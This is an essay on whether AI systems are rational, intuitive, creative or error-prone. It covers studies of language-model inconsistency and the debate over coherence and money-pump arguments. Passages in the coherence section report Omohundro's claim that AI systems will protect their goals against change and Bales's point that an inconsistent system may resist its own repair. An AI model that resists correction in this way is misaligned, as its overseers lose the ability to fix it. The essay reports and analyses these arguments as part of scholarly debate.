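# Irrationality, intuition, creativity and error in artificial intelligence

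## What do rational, intuitive, creative and error-prone mean when said of a machine?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long taken rationality as a standard for the systems they build. Roughly, a rational system holds beliefs that fit its evidence and picks actions that serve its goals. Whether a highly intelligent machine would have to meet that standard is an open question. Some theorists argue that intelligence necessarily makes a system's goals consistent, and others think a machine could by nature be irrational or work by intuition. A related question is whether intelligence requires creativity and a tendency to err. Philosophers, economists and psychologists asked versions of both questions about people long before anyone could ask them about machines. Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and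 Google's Gemini that produce text one small piece at a time.

### A hard proof and an easy choice

On 4 January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, produced a proof for a version of Erdős problem 728, one of many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that in the mathematician Terence Tao's view, the solution came "more or less autonomously", after some initial feedback, and did not copy an existing proof.

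A sibling model, GPT-5.2, did worse at something that looks far easier. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five language models pairs of short stories, each describing a breach of a moral principle such as loyalty or care. They asked which breach was worse, then asked again with the stories in reverse order. Each model judged six sets of pairs, and in 26 of the 30 cases the ranking of principles implied by its answers changed with the order or was inconsistent in some other way. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five but still gave inconsistent results in three of its six sets. One of the rankings from xAI's model, Grok, almost completely reversed.

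The two results come from different set-ups. Wasson and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and read the choice from the first word of the answer, whereas the Pro model works at length before it answers. So the contrast is more between models in a family than within a single model. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, came closer to finding a contradiction within one system. They had 24 models write formal proofs that a program can check line by line, and found that models often include an invalid step in a proof but reject the same step when it is presented on its own. They call this epistemic instability and report a high degree of it even in the best models.

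An error is a mismatch with an outside standard, so a wrong sum is wrong whatever else the calculator displays. Irrationality concerns how a system's own beliefs, choices and evidence fit together. For example, a model's answer to whether betraying an ally is worse than desecrating a shrine shouldn't depend on which story came first, even if we don't know which act is worse. Some tests of rationality therefore need no answer key. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) draws on work in economics that spells out what rational choice implies for a finite list of observed choices. The invalid proof step is both an error and irrational, because it breaks the rules of logic and conflicts with the model's own verdict elsewhere.

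A third interpretation is that a choice that flips expresses no preference at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, argues that a model is only responding to surface form if its answer changes when someone relabels or reorders the options. If so, no two preferences conflict, and the charge of inconsistency does not apply. This is a good reason not to read too much into single answers, but the argument may go too far. Wasson and colleagues point out that people also reverse their moral choices when the order or framing changes, and few conclude from this that people have no preferences. It is safer to claim only that no single ranking could have produced the pattern of choices.

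### Beliefs, goals and the route to an answer

Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and one another, from instrumental rationality, which means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A gambler who stakes his savings on a lucky number because he trusts his horoscope is epistemically irrational, but the bet may be instrumentally rational given his beliefs. A smoker who accepts the medical evidence and wants above all to live long, but lights another cigarette, is instrumentally irrational despite having well-founded beliefs. The term coherence applies to both kinds of rationality and means that an agent's beliefs or preferences are consistent with one another.

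Economists gave instrumental rationality a formula. Each action is scored by multiplying the value (utility) of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, and the rational choice is the action with the highest score. An agent whose choices fit this formula is an expected-utility maximiser. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a choice between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100. If utility is just money, the gamble is the better choice because it is worth 0.1 × 100 = $10. Someone for whom the first $5 matters far more than the next $95 can turn the gamble down and still be a maximiser. The formula leaves open what the agent should value, so even an agent with terrible goals can be rational in this sense.

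It also matters whether one is judging the output or the process behind it. A system acts rationally if what it does serves its goals, and reasons rationally if it reaches its conclusions by sound steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built their test around proofs because models sometimes reach the right answer through spurious inferences, and a test of final answers would count these as successes. Wasson and colleagues similarly point out that a perfectly orderly moral ranking could come from a process with no moral content. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) blurs the two senses by defining a reasoning path as rational if and only if the strategy behind it maximises expected utility over the outcomes. This definition judges reasoning by its results, so a strategy of reciting memorised answers would pass if the answers were good enough.

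### How the field has used the word

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the literature and finds no agreed definition of a rational agent. AI researchers mostly ask whether a system reaches the best outcome it could expect. Economists look for consistent preferences, and philosophers for justified beliefs and actions. Some psychologists, following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, document how people break the rules of logic and probability. Others, including Gerd Gigerenzer, reply that people reason quite sensibly given their limited time, knowledge and attention.

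For their own analysis Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi adopt the strictest standard available, perfect rationality, on which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information. They then sort departures from it into four kinds:

- Bounded rationality, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, covers agents that settle for the first option that is good enough.
- Random behaviour includes the arbitrary actions that a learning system tries now and then to see whether they pay better than the familiar ones.
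- Profit non-maximising play gives up some expected gain, for instance to limit the worst possible loss against an unpredictable opponent.
- Human irrationality enters artificial agents when designers build it in on purpose, or when the agents absorb it from data.

For every kind of irrationality, the survey cites settings in which the "irrational" behaviour does best. This partly reflects how behaviour is classified. An agent that tries things at random to raise its long-run reward looks irrational only to someone who judges each action in isolation, and the survey more or less concedes this when it lets the longer-term motive decide whether randomness counts as rational. Biases that come from data are a harder case, since nobody chose them for a purpose.

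No real computer has unlimited time, so every machine falls short of perfect rationality on hard enough problems, and calling one irrational for that reason is not very informative. Stuart Russell, whose taxonomy the survey uses, proposed a more useful standard called bounded optimality, which is the best behaviour achievable with the available computing resources. A system that falls short of this standard has a fault that someone could in principle correct.

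*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects to the utility standard altogether. It argues that if we judge whether conduct is good by whether it maximises utility, then "rational" and "ethical" mean the same thing and nobody could act rationally but unethically. This argument seems to depend on a utilitarian view of ethics, which many philosophers reject. Its stronger objection is that consistency among preferences is a thinner notion of rationality than the ordinary one, in which a rational being acts for reasons and can offer them.

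The survey also records a disagreement about what intelligence is. Russell proposed to define machine intelligence by the kinds of rationality or optimality just mentioned, while the psychologist Keith Stanovich treats rationality as broader than what intelligence tests measure. Under Russell's definition, an intelligent machine is necessarily rational. It is more informative to define capability as how well a system succeeds at tasks and intelligence as capability across many kinds of task, and then to use argument and evidence to determine how intelligence relates to rationality.

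### Intuition, creativity and hallucination

Intuition is a judgement, good or bad, reached quickly by learned recognition, without explicit steps that could be reported. A chess master uses it to see at a glance that a position is lost. Psychologists often assign such judgements to "System 1", their label for fast, automatic thinking, and slow rule-following to "System 2". The survey notes that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio compared the deep learning systems of 2019 to System 1.

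Creativity means producing things that are new and also useful or fitting. By this definition, neither random strings of letters nor well-made copies are creative. Novelty is hard to measure even in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on open problems, notes that solutions often combine existing ideas and techniques, even when the arrangement is new.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a generative model, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Machines also make many errors of other kinds, such as a multiplication mistake or an invalid proof step that nobody would find plausible.

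### One question, many times over

Errors also differ in how often they recur when the same question is repeated. A trick question that circulated in early 2026 asks whether a user who wants a clean car and lives 100 metres from a car wash should drive there or walk. The user has to drive, because the car must be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Sonnet 4.6 with an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering, given either alone or within a long prompt. The software vendor Opper used a distance of 50 metres and ten runs per model in its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*.

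| Source | Model and prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, bare question | 0 of 20 |
| *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, instruction inside a long prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Opper | GPT-5 | 7 of 10 |
| *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, instruction alone | 20 of 20 |

Sonnet 4.5 shows systematic error. It makes the same mistake every time, so asking again won't help. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning. GPT-5's misses look more like random error, and taking its most common answer over many runs would probably give the right one. The 6-out-of-20 result mixes the two kinds of error, and there the most common answer would usually be wrong. Researchers have measured how a model's total error divides between its consistent and random parts. The results here come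 from tiny samples on one puzzle, and their sources include an independent researcher and a company blog, so they are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for measuring either kind of error.

Larger tests suggest that the systematic part comes from how models respond to distance. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the wording and the distance for seven models, and six of them preferred walking under all six phrasings. In every model, the preference for walking changed with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is the right thing to consider. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving only because its curves started lower, so it acted rationally on this question without reasoning rationally.

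Models that overlook the fact that a car wash needs a car may still have that knowledge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, surrounded by numbers that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. When the researchers asked about the same facts without the distracting task, models that had just failed could often supply the relevant common sense. This suggests that the models failed to use knowledge they had, which deserves to be called irrationality. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers selected items that made models fail.

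### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, through the network and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token, or fragment of text, that comes next. The weights can capture any regularity that helps prediction, including grammar, chemistry and the writers' prejudices.

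Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Tak and colleagues found that models that did this satisfied standard axioms of rational choice more often than models that answered directly, so the order effects in the moral test might not persist with reasoning switched on.

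The last stage is sampling. The network computes a score for every possible next token, and the probability of picking a token is proportional to exp(score/*T*), where the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. If "walk" scores 2.2 points higher than "drive", the model picks "walk" about 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, nearly 99% at 0.5 and 75% at 2. "Walk" remains the more likely choice at every temperature, so a low temperature can make a systematic error more frequent. Outsiders can't always adjust the setting. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature a user supplies, so researchers who test it have to accept the provider's default.

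### What "separable" and "innate" can mean

Whether error or creativity is separable from intelligence depends on what would count as coming apart, and there are at least four candidates.

Two things are conceptually separable if describing a case of one without the other involves no contradiction. A pocket calculator is accurate but not at all creative, so accuracy and creativity are separable in this sense, though this is easy to show and settles little.

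To test whether two abilities are separable in correlation, researchers measure both across many individuals or systems. Wu and colleagues report that resistance to their traps closely tracked general reasoning ability across the twelve models. A different group might show a different pattern.

Two behaviours share a mechanism if the same inner process produces both, so that changing one changes the other. Tak and colleagues suspect such a link. The step-by-step reasoning that made models more consistent also seemed to make them more sensitive to prompts that induced an emotion such as fear.

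Two traits are separable in the engineering sense if a builder can, by whatever means, make a complete system that has one without the other. Early in 2026 The Decoder reported on a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, of which only one to two percent succeeded. Epoch AI requires solutions in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. If a builder adds such a checker to screen the model's output, the combined system releases only valid proofs, although the model errs as often as before.

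"Innate" is also ambiguous. It can mean fixed by architecture, the design of the network before any training. Most language models process text from left to right, so they encode the first option in a question before they reach the second. This may contribute to order effects, but it is probably not the only cause, since some models show much weaker effects than others. "Innate" can also mean acquired in pretraining, as when a model picks up a stereotype from its training text. Such a trait is present before later training begins, but different text might not have produced it, and further training may remove it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the word for attitudes to risk that differ between laboratories' models. Further training moved those attitudes in an open model to preset targets with high precision, so "innate" can't mean fixed by architecture there.

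## Must an intelligent agent have consistent goals?

The best-known argument that a highly capable machine could not be irrational comes from economics. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will eventually give up things it values for nothing, and a capable agent would not let this happen. If the argument works, a very intelligent agent with inconsistent goals is close to a contradiction in terms. The argument therefore concerns whether intelligence and consistent goals are conceptually separable, and it does not depend on how present AI systems behave.

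### The argument from sure loss

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, popularised the argument with two papers, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and summarised it in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that companies and animals have rivals who profit from their inconsistencies, and that competition gradually removes the weaknesses being exploited. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own software, he argued, could look for every possible weakness before a rival exploited it. It could then remove those it could fix without using too many resources, until it behaved as an expected-utility maximiser.

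Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defended a similar view at length in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In outline, the argument runs:

1. An agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser can make a series of choices, each of them willingly, that adds up to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not make such choices.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

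A sure loss here means a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another does better in some respect that the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, so a machine could fit the formula without storing a utility function. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he succeeds, his spending will look as though he had set a fixed price on a life, even if he finds such a price repugnant and never has one in mind.

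Like Russell, Omohundro builds some rationality into his definition of intelligence. He calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so a system without a settled goal hardly counts as intelligent.

### A penny a trade

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, as in an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). It has a quince and $10, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It pays a trader one penny to swap the quince for a pear, a second to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a quince. It now has a quince again, but only $9.97. After 333 rounds, it has a quince and one penny. Economists call a series of trades that drains an agent in this way a money pump.

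No set of scores could describe these preferences, because the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince and the quince higher than the apple. Any consistent ranking would stop the money pump, and three fruits can be ranked in six ways without ties. So the argument gives the agent a reason to have a consistent ranking but no reason to choose a particular one.

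An agent can suffer this loss even without a cunning trader to exploit it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then swaps one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and at two or three when selling. An agent that trades at one steady set of rates can't lose this way, and a steady set of rates between goods is more or less what a utility function is.

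### Four axioms

Most choices involve risk, so economists state the conditions for consistency in terms of lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it likes X at least as much as Y. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the expected-utility formula fits an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

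- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Preferences line up in the way that heights do.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves the preference as it was.
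- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, for which pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will give up a middling outcome for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor enough chance.

The fruit trader's circular preferences break transitivity. The economist Maurice Allais showed that people often break independence. In Yudkowsky's version of the puzzle, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the player first flips a coin and gets nothing if it lands heads. By independence, anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 50% chance of it.

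Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by adding a switch that sets which prize is available if the coin lands tails. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch from the $1 million to the gamble on $5 million. If the coin lands tails, moving the switch back guarantees the million, so the player pays another penny to do it. But a player who thought one minute ahead would foresee the second payment and leave the switch alone. Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and for the proof he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

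### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise proves it.

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit the expected-utility formula | Any link to sure losses |
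| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | Both of these |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Any reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

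The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, because it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy completeness and transitivity, and those axioms are a large part of what the argument is meant to establish. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooked both completeness and continuity in his own 2007 derivation.

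Money-pump arguments might fill this gap, and a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers them for each of the four axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments are not theorems, since each depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses. He adds that Gustafsson wanted to show what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument predicts what machines will be like. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they fail if nothing forces an agent to have complete preferences.

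### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, in which case its preferences are incomplete. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference. This is his reply to the argument that an agent facing two options has to do something, and so must be indifferent if it shows no steady preference.

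Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, which differ from indifference. When someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, breaks the tie. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills won't mind which they get, but they will prefer one if it gains an eleventh bill. Many people would also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg would not make them prefer it. These people have a preferential gap, because they neither like the egg at least as much as the album nor like the album at least as much as the egg.

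Gustafsson discusses a money pump, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang, that appears to make them lose money. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar, and has a gap between the album and the egg, whether or not the dollar comes with the egg.

1. A trader offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar. The agent has no preference either way, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. Again the agent has no preference, and again it may accept.

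If the agent accepts both offers, it has the egg without the dollar. It strictly prefers the egg with the dollar, which it could have had by refusing to trade, so its strategy is dominated.

The argument is weak because it shows only that the agent may make these trades. In the fruit example the agent's preferences require every trade, but here they allow it to refuse at both steps. Thornley therefore gives the agent a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has passed up the egg with the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It does not act against any preference, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

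The policy also works in longer sequences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. Suppose the policy did force such an agent to act against a preference. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C, although it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. But the agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and would have taken A instead of turning it down.

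An agent without foresight has no such guarantee. Thornley thinks any resulting loss comes from the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning and need not indicate a defect in its preferences. That seems to be the right explanation of the loss, but it means that the policy works best for agents that know more about their future than real ones do. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has refused, so two agents with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently because their histories differ.

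### The replies under the post

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he could supply the missing pieces. His argument for transitivity was that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay pennies to keep trading around the cycle. Where an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction kept the money pump going, and the agent would have no grounds to object. He wrote that combining these arguments with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

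Thornley replied that the circular money pump establishes only acyclicity, which forbids loops of preference. Transitivity is stronger, because it also requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If the agent instead has no preference between A and C, it violates transitivity but has no loop to exploit. The argument that an agent can be exploited by swapping goods between which it has a preference gap is also open to objection, because the agent can adopt a policy of never taking anything worse than an option it has rejected.

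Another commenter found a money pump for one version of this case. An agent that is strictly indifferent between A and C will pay a dollar to go from C to B, pay another to go from B to A, and then accept a dollar to return to C, for a net loss of a dollar. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that the pump fails when there is a gap between A and C, because a dollar may not be enough to move the agent from A to C. In another proposed pump, the agent chooses C over A at the start and then pays two pennies to get back to A. An agent with foresight avoids this loss by taking A at the start, because it can see that choosing C means ending up with A minus two pennies.

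Thornley has the stronger logical argument, because a theorem that assumes complete and transitive preferences can't show that agents will have them. The remaining dispute is over whether the exceptions matter. One commenter suggested that an agent with a single gap in its preferences differs only trivially from a maximiser, and another that an agent following the policy behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. Thornley accepted the point about a single gap but noted that agents can have any number of gaps, and that those with many may act quite unlike maximisers. He has since proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that people can still shut them down.

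### If everything is a maximiser

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that knowing a machine will maximise expected utility tells us nothing about what it will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his reasoning before criticising it. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it makes exactly the twitch that it does make in each situation, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. A similar function can be defined for any other behaviour.

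The same reasoning applies to the fruit trader. Perhaps the agent wanted a pear at noon, an apple at one and a quince at two, and thought three pennies a fair price for the variety. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted the trip, so the airline has not used her as a money pump.

Thornley holds that capable agents need not be maximisers and Shah holds that everything is one, but these claims are compatible because they differ in what the utility function may range over. If it covers a fixed list of outcomes, such as which fruit the agent ends up with, the conclusion of the coherence argument is substantive but doesn't follow from the theorems. If it may cover entire histories, the conclusion is true of any agent, even one that only twitches, so it can't be used to predict behaviour. Defenders of the argument therefore need some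 reason beyond the axioms to think that advanced agents will care mainly about ordinary outcomes.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thinks that Shah's point is logically correct but that people draw too much from it. A behaviour can be possible for a coherent agent without being likely. And an agent's coherence depends on its actual beliefs and preferences, so it isn't coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function for it.

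She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than $5 bought at the start. If the program has preferences for gym access, better access and saving money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the program simply likes that sequence of purchases.

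The pressure toward coherence could come from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects it to make agents more goal-directed in the everyday sense, because an agent that sometimes works toward a goal and sometimes against it gets less done. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones would be more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of swaps.

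AI Impacts lists several conditions for an agent to reform itself in this way. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread across all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change its preferences, when it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade along the way was good. It must also be able to change its preferences. An earlier critique of Omohundro, *AI prediction case study 5*, objected on similar grounds that the theorem does not directly imply that a machine will be driven to become a maximiser. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and she observes that humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

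### Is consistency worth the cost?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) weighs what a machine would gain from immunity to money pumps against what it would have to give up, and finds the gain smaller than it looks. To use a money pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods in question. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent against fraud, threats or a trader who understands the market better, which are the usual ways of taking advantage of someone.

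Successful organisations seem to get by without this immunity. Suppose that a company board of three decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol), Y to Z (Alice and Bob), and Z to X (Bob and Carol), so the board has circular preferences even though each member is consistent. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, which suggests that the inconsistency does them little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh it.

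Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at finance or engineering. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, although approximations may be feasible. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but replies that a powerful machine's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to notice. The machine would then look coherent to us, but this leaves open whether its goals are in fact consistent.

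The most interesting drawback Bales identifies applies directly to Omohundro's picture of a machine that repairs itself. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must drop one of these preferences to design a consistent successor. If it drops the preference for C over A, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the present system's standards. Omohundro argues elsewhere in the same lecture that AI systems will protect their goals against change. If he is right, an inconsistent system has a motive to resist the repair that his argument predicts.

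Bales also finds a gap in the argument for continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small, violates that axiom. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. That may be foolish, but each payment slightly reduces the risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the argument for completeness, and suspects that the money pump does succeed if the aim is only to model how a system behaves.

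### What the argument does establish

For an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences over a fixed set of outcomes, the link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility is proven, and nobody in this debate disputes it. Thornley also accepts that future systems may maximise expected utility for reasons unconnected with money pumps, such as how developers train them.

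For other agents, Bales argues that the work of making a system capable will tend to push it towards behaviour that resists exploitation, most strongly in situations that it meets often and where somebody stands to gain from its mistakes. On this view, consistency should vary with the setting. A program that trades all day against alert competitors would lose money within hours if its preferences were circular, and its owners would notice. The chatbots that Wasson and colleagues tested changed their ranking of moral principles with the order of the stories. Such a chatbot loses nothing by contradicting itself unless someone finds a way to profit from the inconsistency or its developers decide to train it away.

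## Could an AI system be irrational by nature?

Even if nothing forces a machine to be fully consistent, some philosophers think there is a limit to how inconsistent it could be, because a system that is irrational enough no longer has beliefs or goals at all. If they are right, a machine could be irrational in some ways only if it were mostly rational. This limit would hold whatever engineers built, because it comes from what it means to have beliefs and goals.

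### The least rationality a mind can have

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set a strict limit on how irrational a speaker could be. In his essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter hears a certain sentence whenever it rains, but knows neither what it means nor what the speaker believes. Knowing either would help to work out the other, so the interpreter needs somewhere to start. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

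Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. In one of his examples, a person who wonders whether a gun is loaded must already believe that a gun is a weapon and a lasting physical object. Without enough of these beliefs, the thought would not be about a gun. For this reason, Davidson did not treat the principle of charity as a guess that might turn out wrong. On this view, a machine could contradict itself about which moral breach is worse, as chatbots do, but it could not be completely irrational, because a system whose output fitted no pattern of belief would be neither rational nor irrational.

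In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak concludes that a believer need only make some of the inferences that its beliefs call for and remove some of its contradictions, because every real thinker has limited time and memory. A truth table that checks 138 independent beliefs for consistency has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years. Better methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case.

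Cherniak gives the example of a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man has the relevant belief but fails to bring it to mind. The language models that overlooked hidden impossibilities, but supplied the missing common sense when asked directly, failed in a similar way. By Cherniak's standard, such a lapse doesn't show that the beliefs are missing if the system uses them often enough elsewhere, though he doesn't specify how often is enough. His standard allows a machine to have large and lasting inconsistencies, and his argument suggests that no finite machine with many beliefs could be sure of having none.

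### Bad thinking or no thinking?

Two philosophers have used a limit like Davidson's to argue that language models have no thoughts. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, reason as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the reasoning for the two premises before disputing the first. A thinker counts as rational here if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. The first premise allows for ordinary human bias. It is based on an extreme case, since Stoljar and Zhang think we should not regard a creature as a thinker at all if none of its beliefs ever supports another. The second premise is based on the idea that a language model's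 beliefs, if it has any, are about patterns among words. A model that inferred that the ground is wet from a fact about the word "rain" would be confusing words with things, though it might reason correctly if its conclusions were also about words.

The second premise looks doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain models of the world. Formal proofs are also a problem for the premise, because whether a step follows depends on its form, whatever the symbols stand for. A model seems to make many correct inferences if it writes proofs that a checking program accepts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models also write steps that they reject when shown those steps alone, but Cherniak's standard allows a mixed record.

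Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise, arguing that being irrational already involves thinking. An irrational system makes incorrect inferences, and making inferences is a form of thinking. An incorrect inference is still an inference, as a teacher assumes when marking a pupil's faulty proof. They find that this argument holds on three quite different theories of inference. On the least demanding theory, a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes stuck in deep sand still makes an inference when the sand is too shallow and she gets kicked.

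This seems right about single inferences, but it doesn't refute the first premise. If irrational models think, and models that think are rational, it follows only that no language model is irrational. To refute the premise, Gottlieb and colleagues need a thinker that isn't rational, and the dispute is about whether one could exist. Davidson could say that a thinker can make some irrational inferences but not only irrational ones, just as a chess player can make an illegal move, but someone who made only illegal moves would not be playing chess.

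Their other proposal, if correct, would refute the premise. They suggest that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association, as when "Paris" brings "France" to mind. Such thinking responds to repeated experience but not to reasons, so it is neither rational nor irrational. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the real cause was poison.

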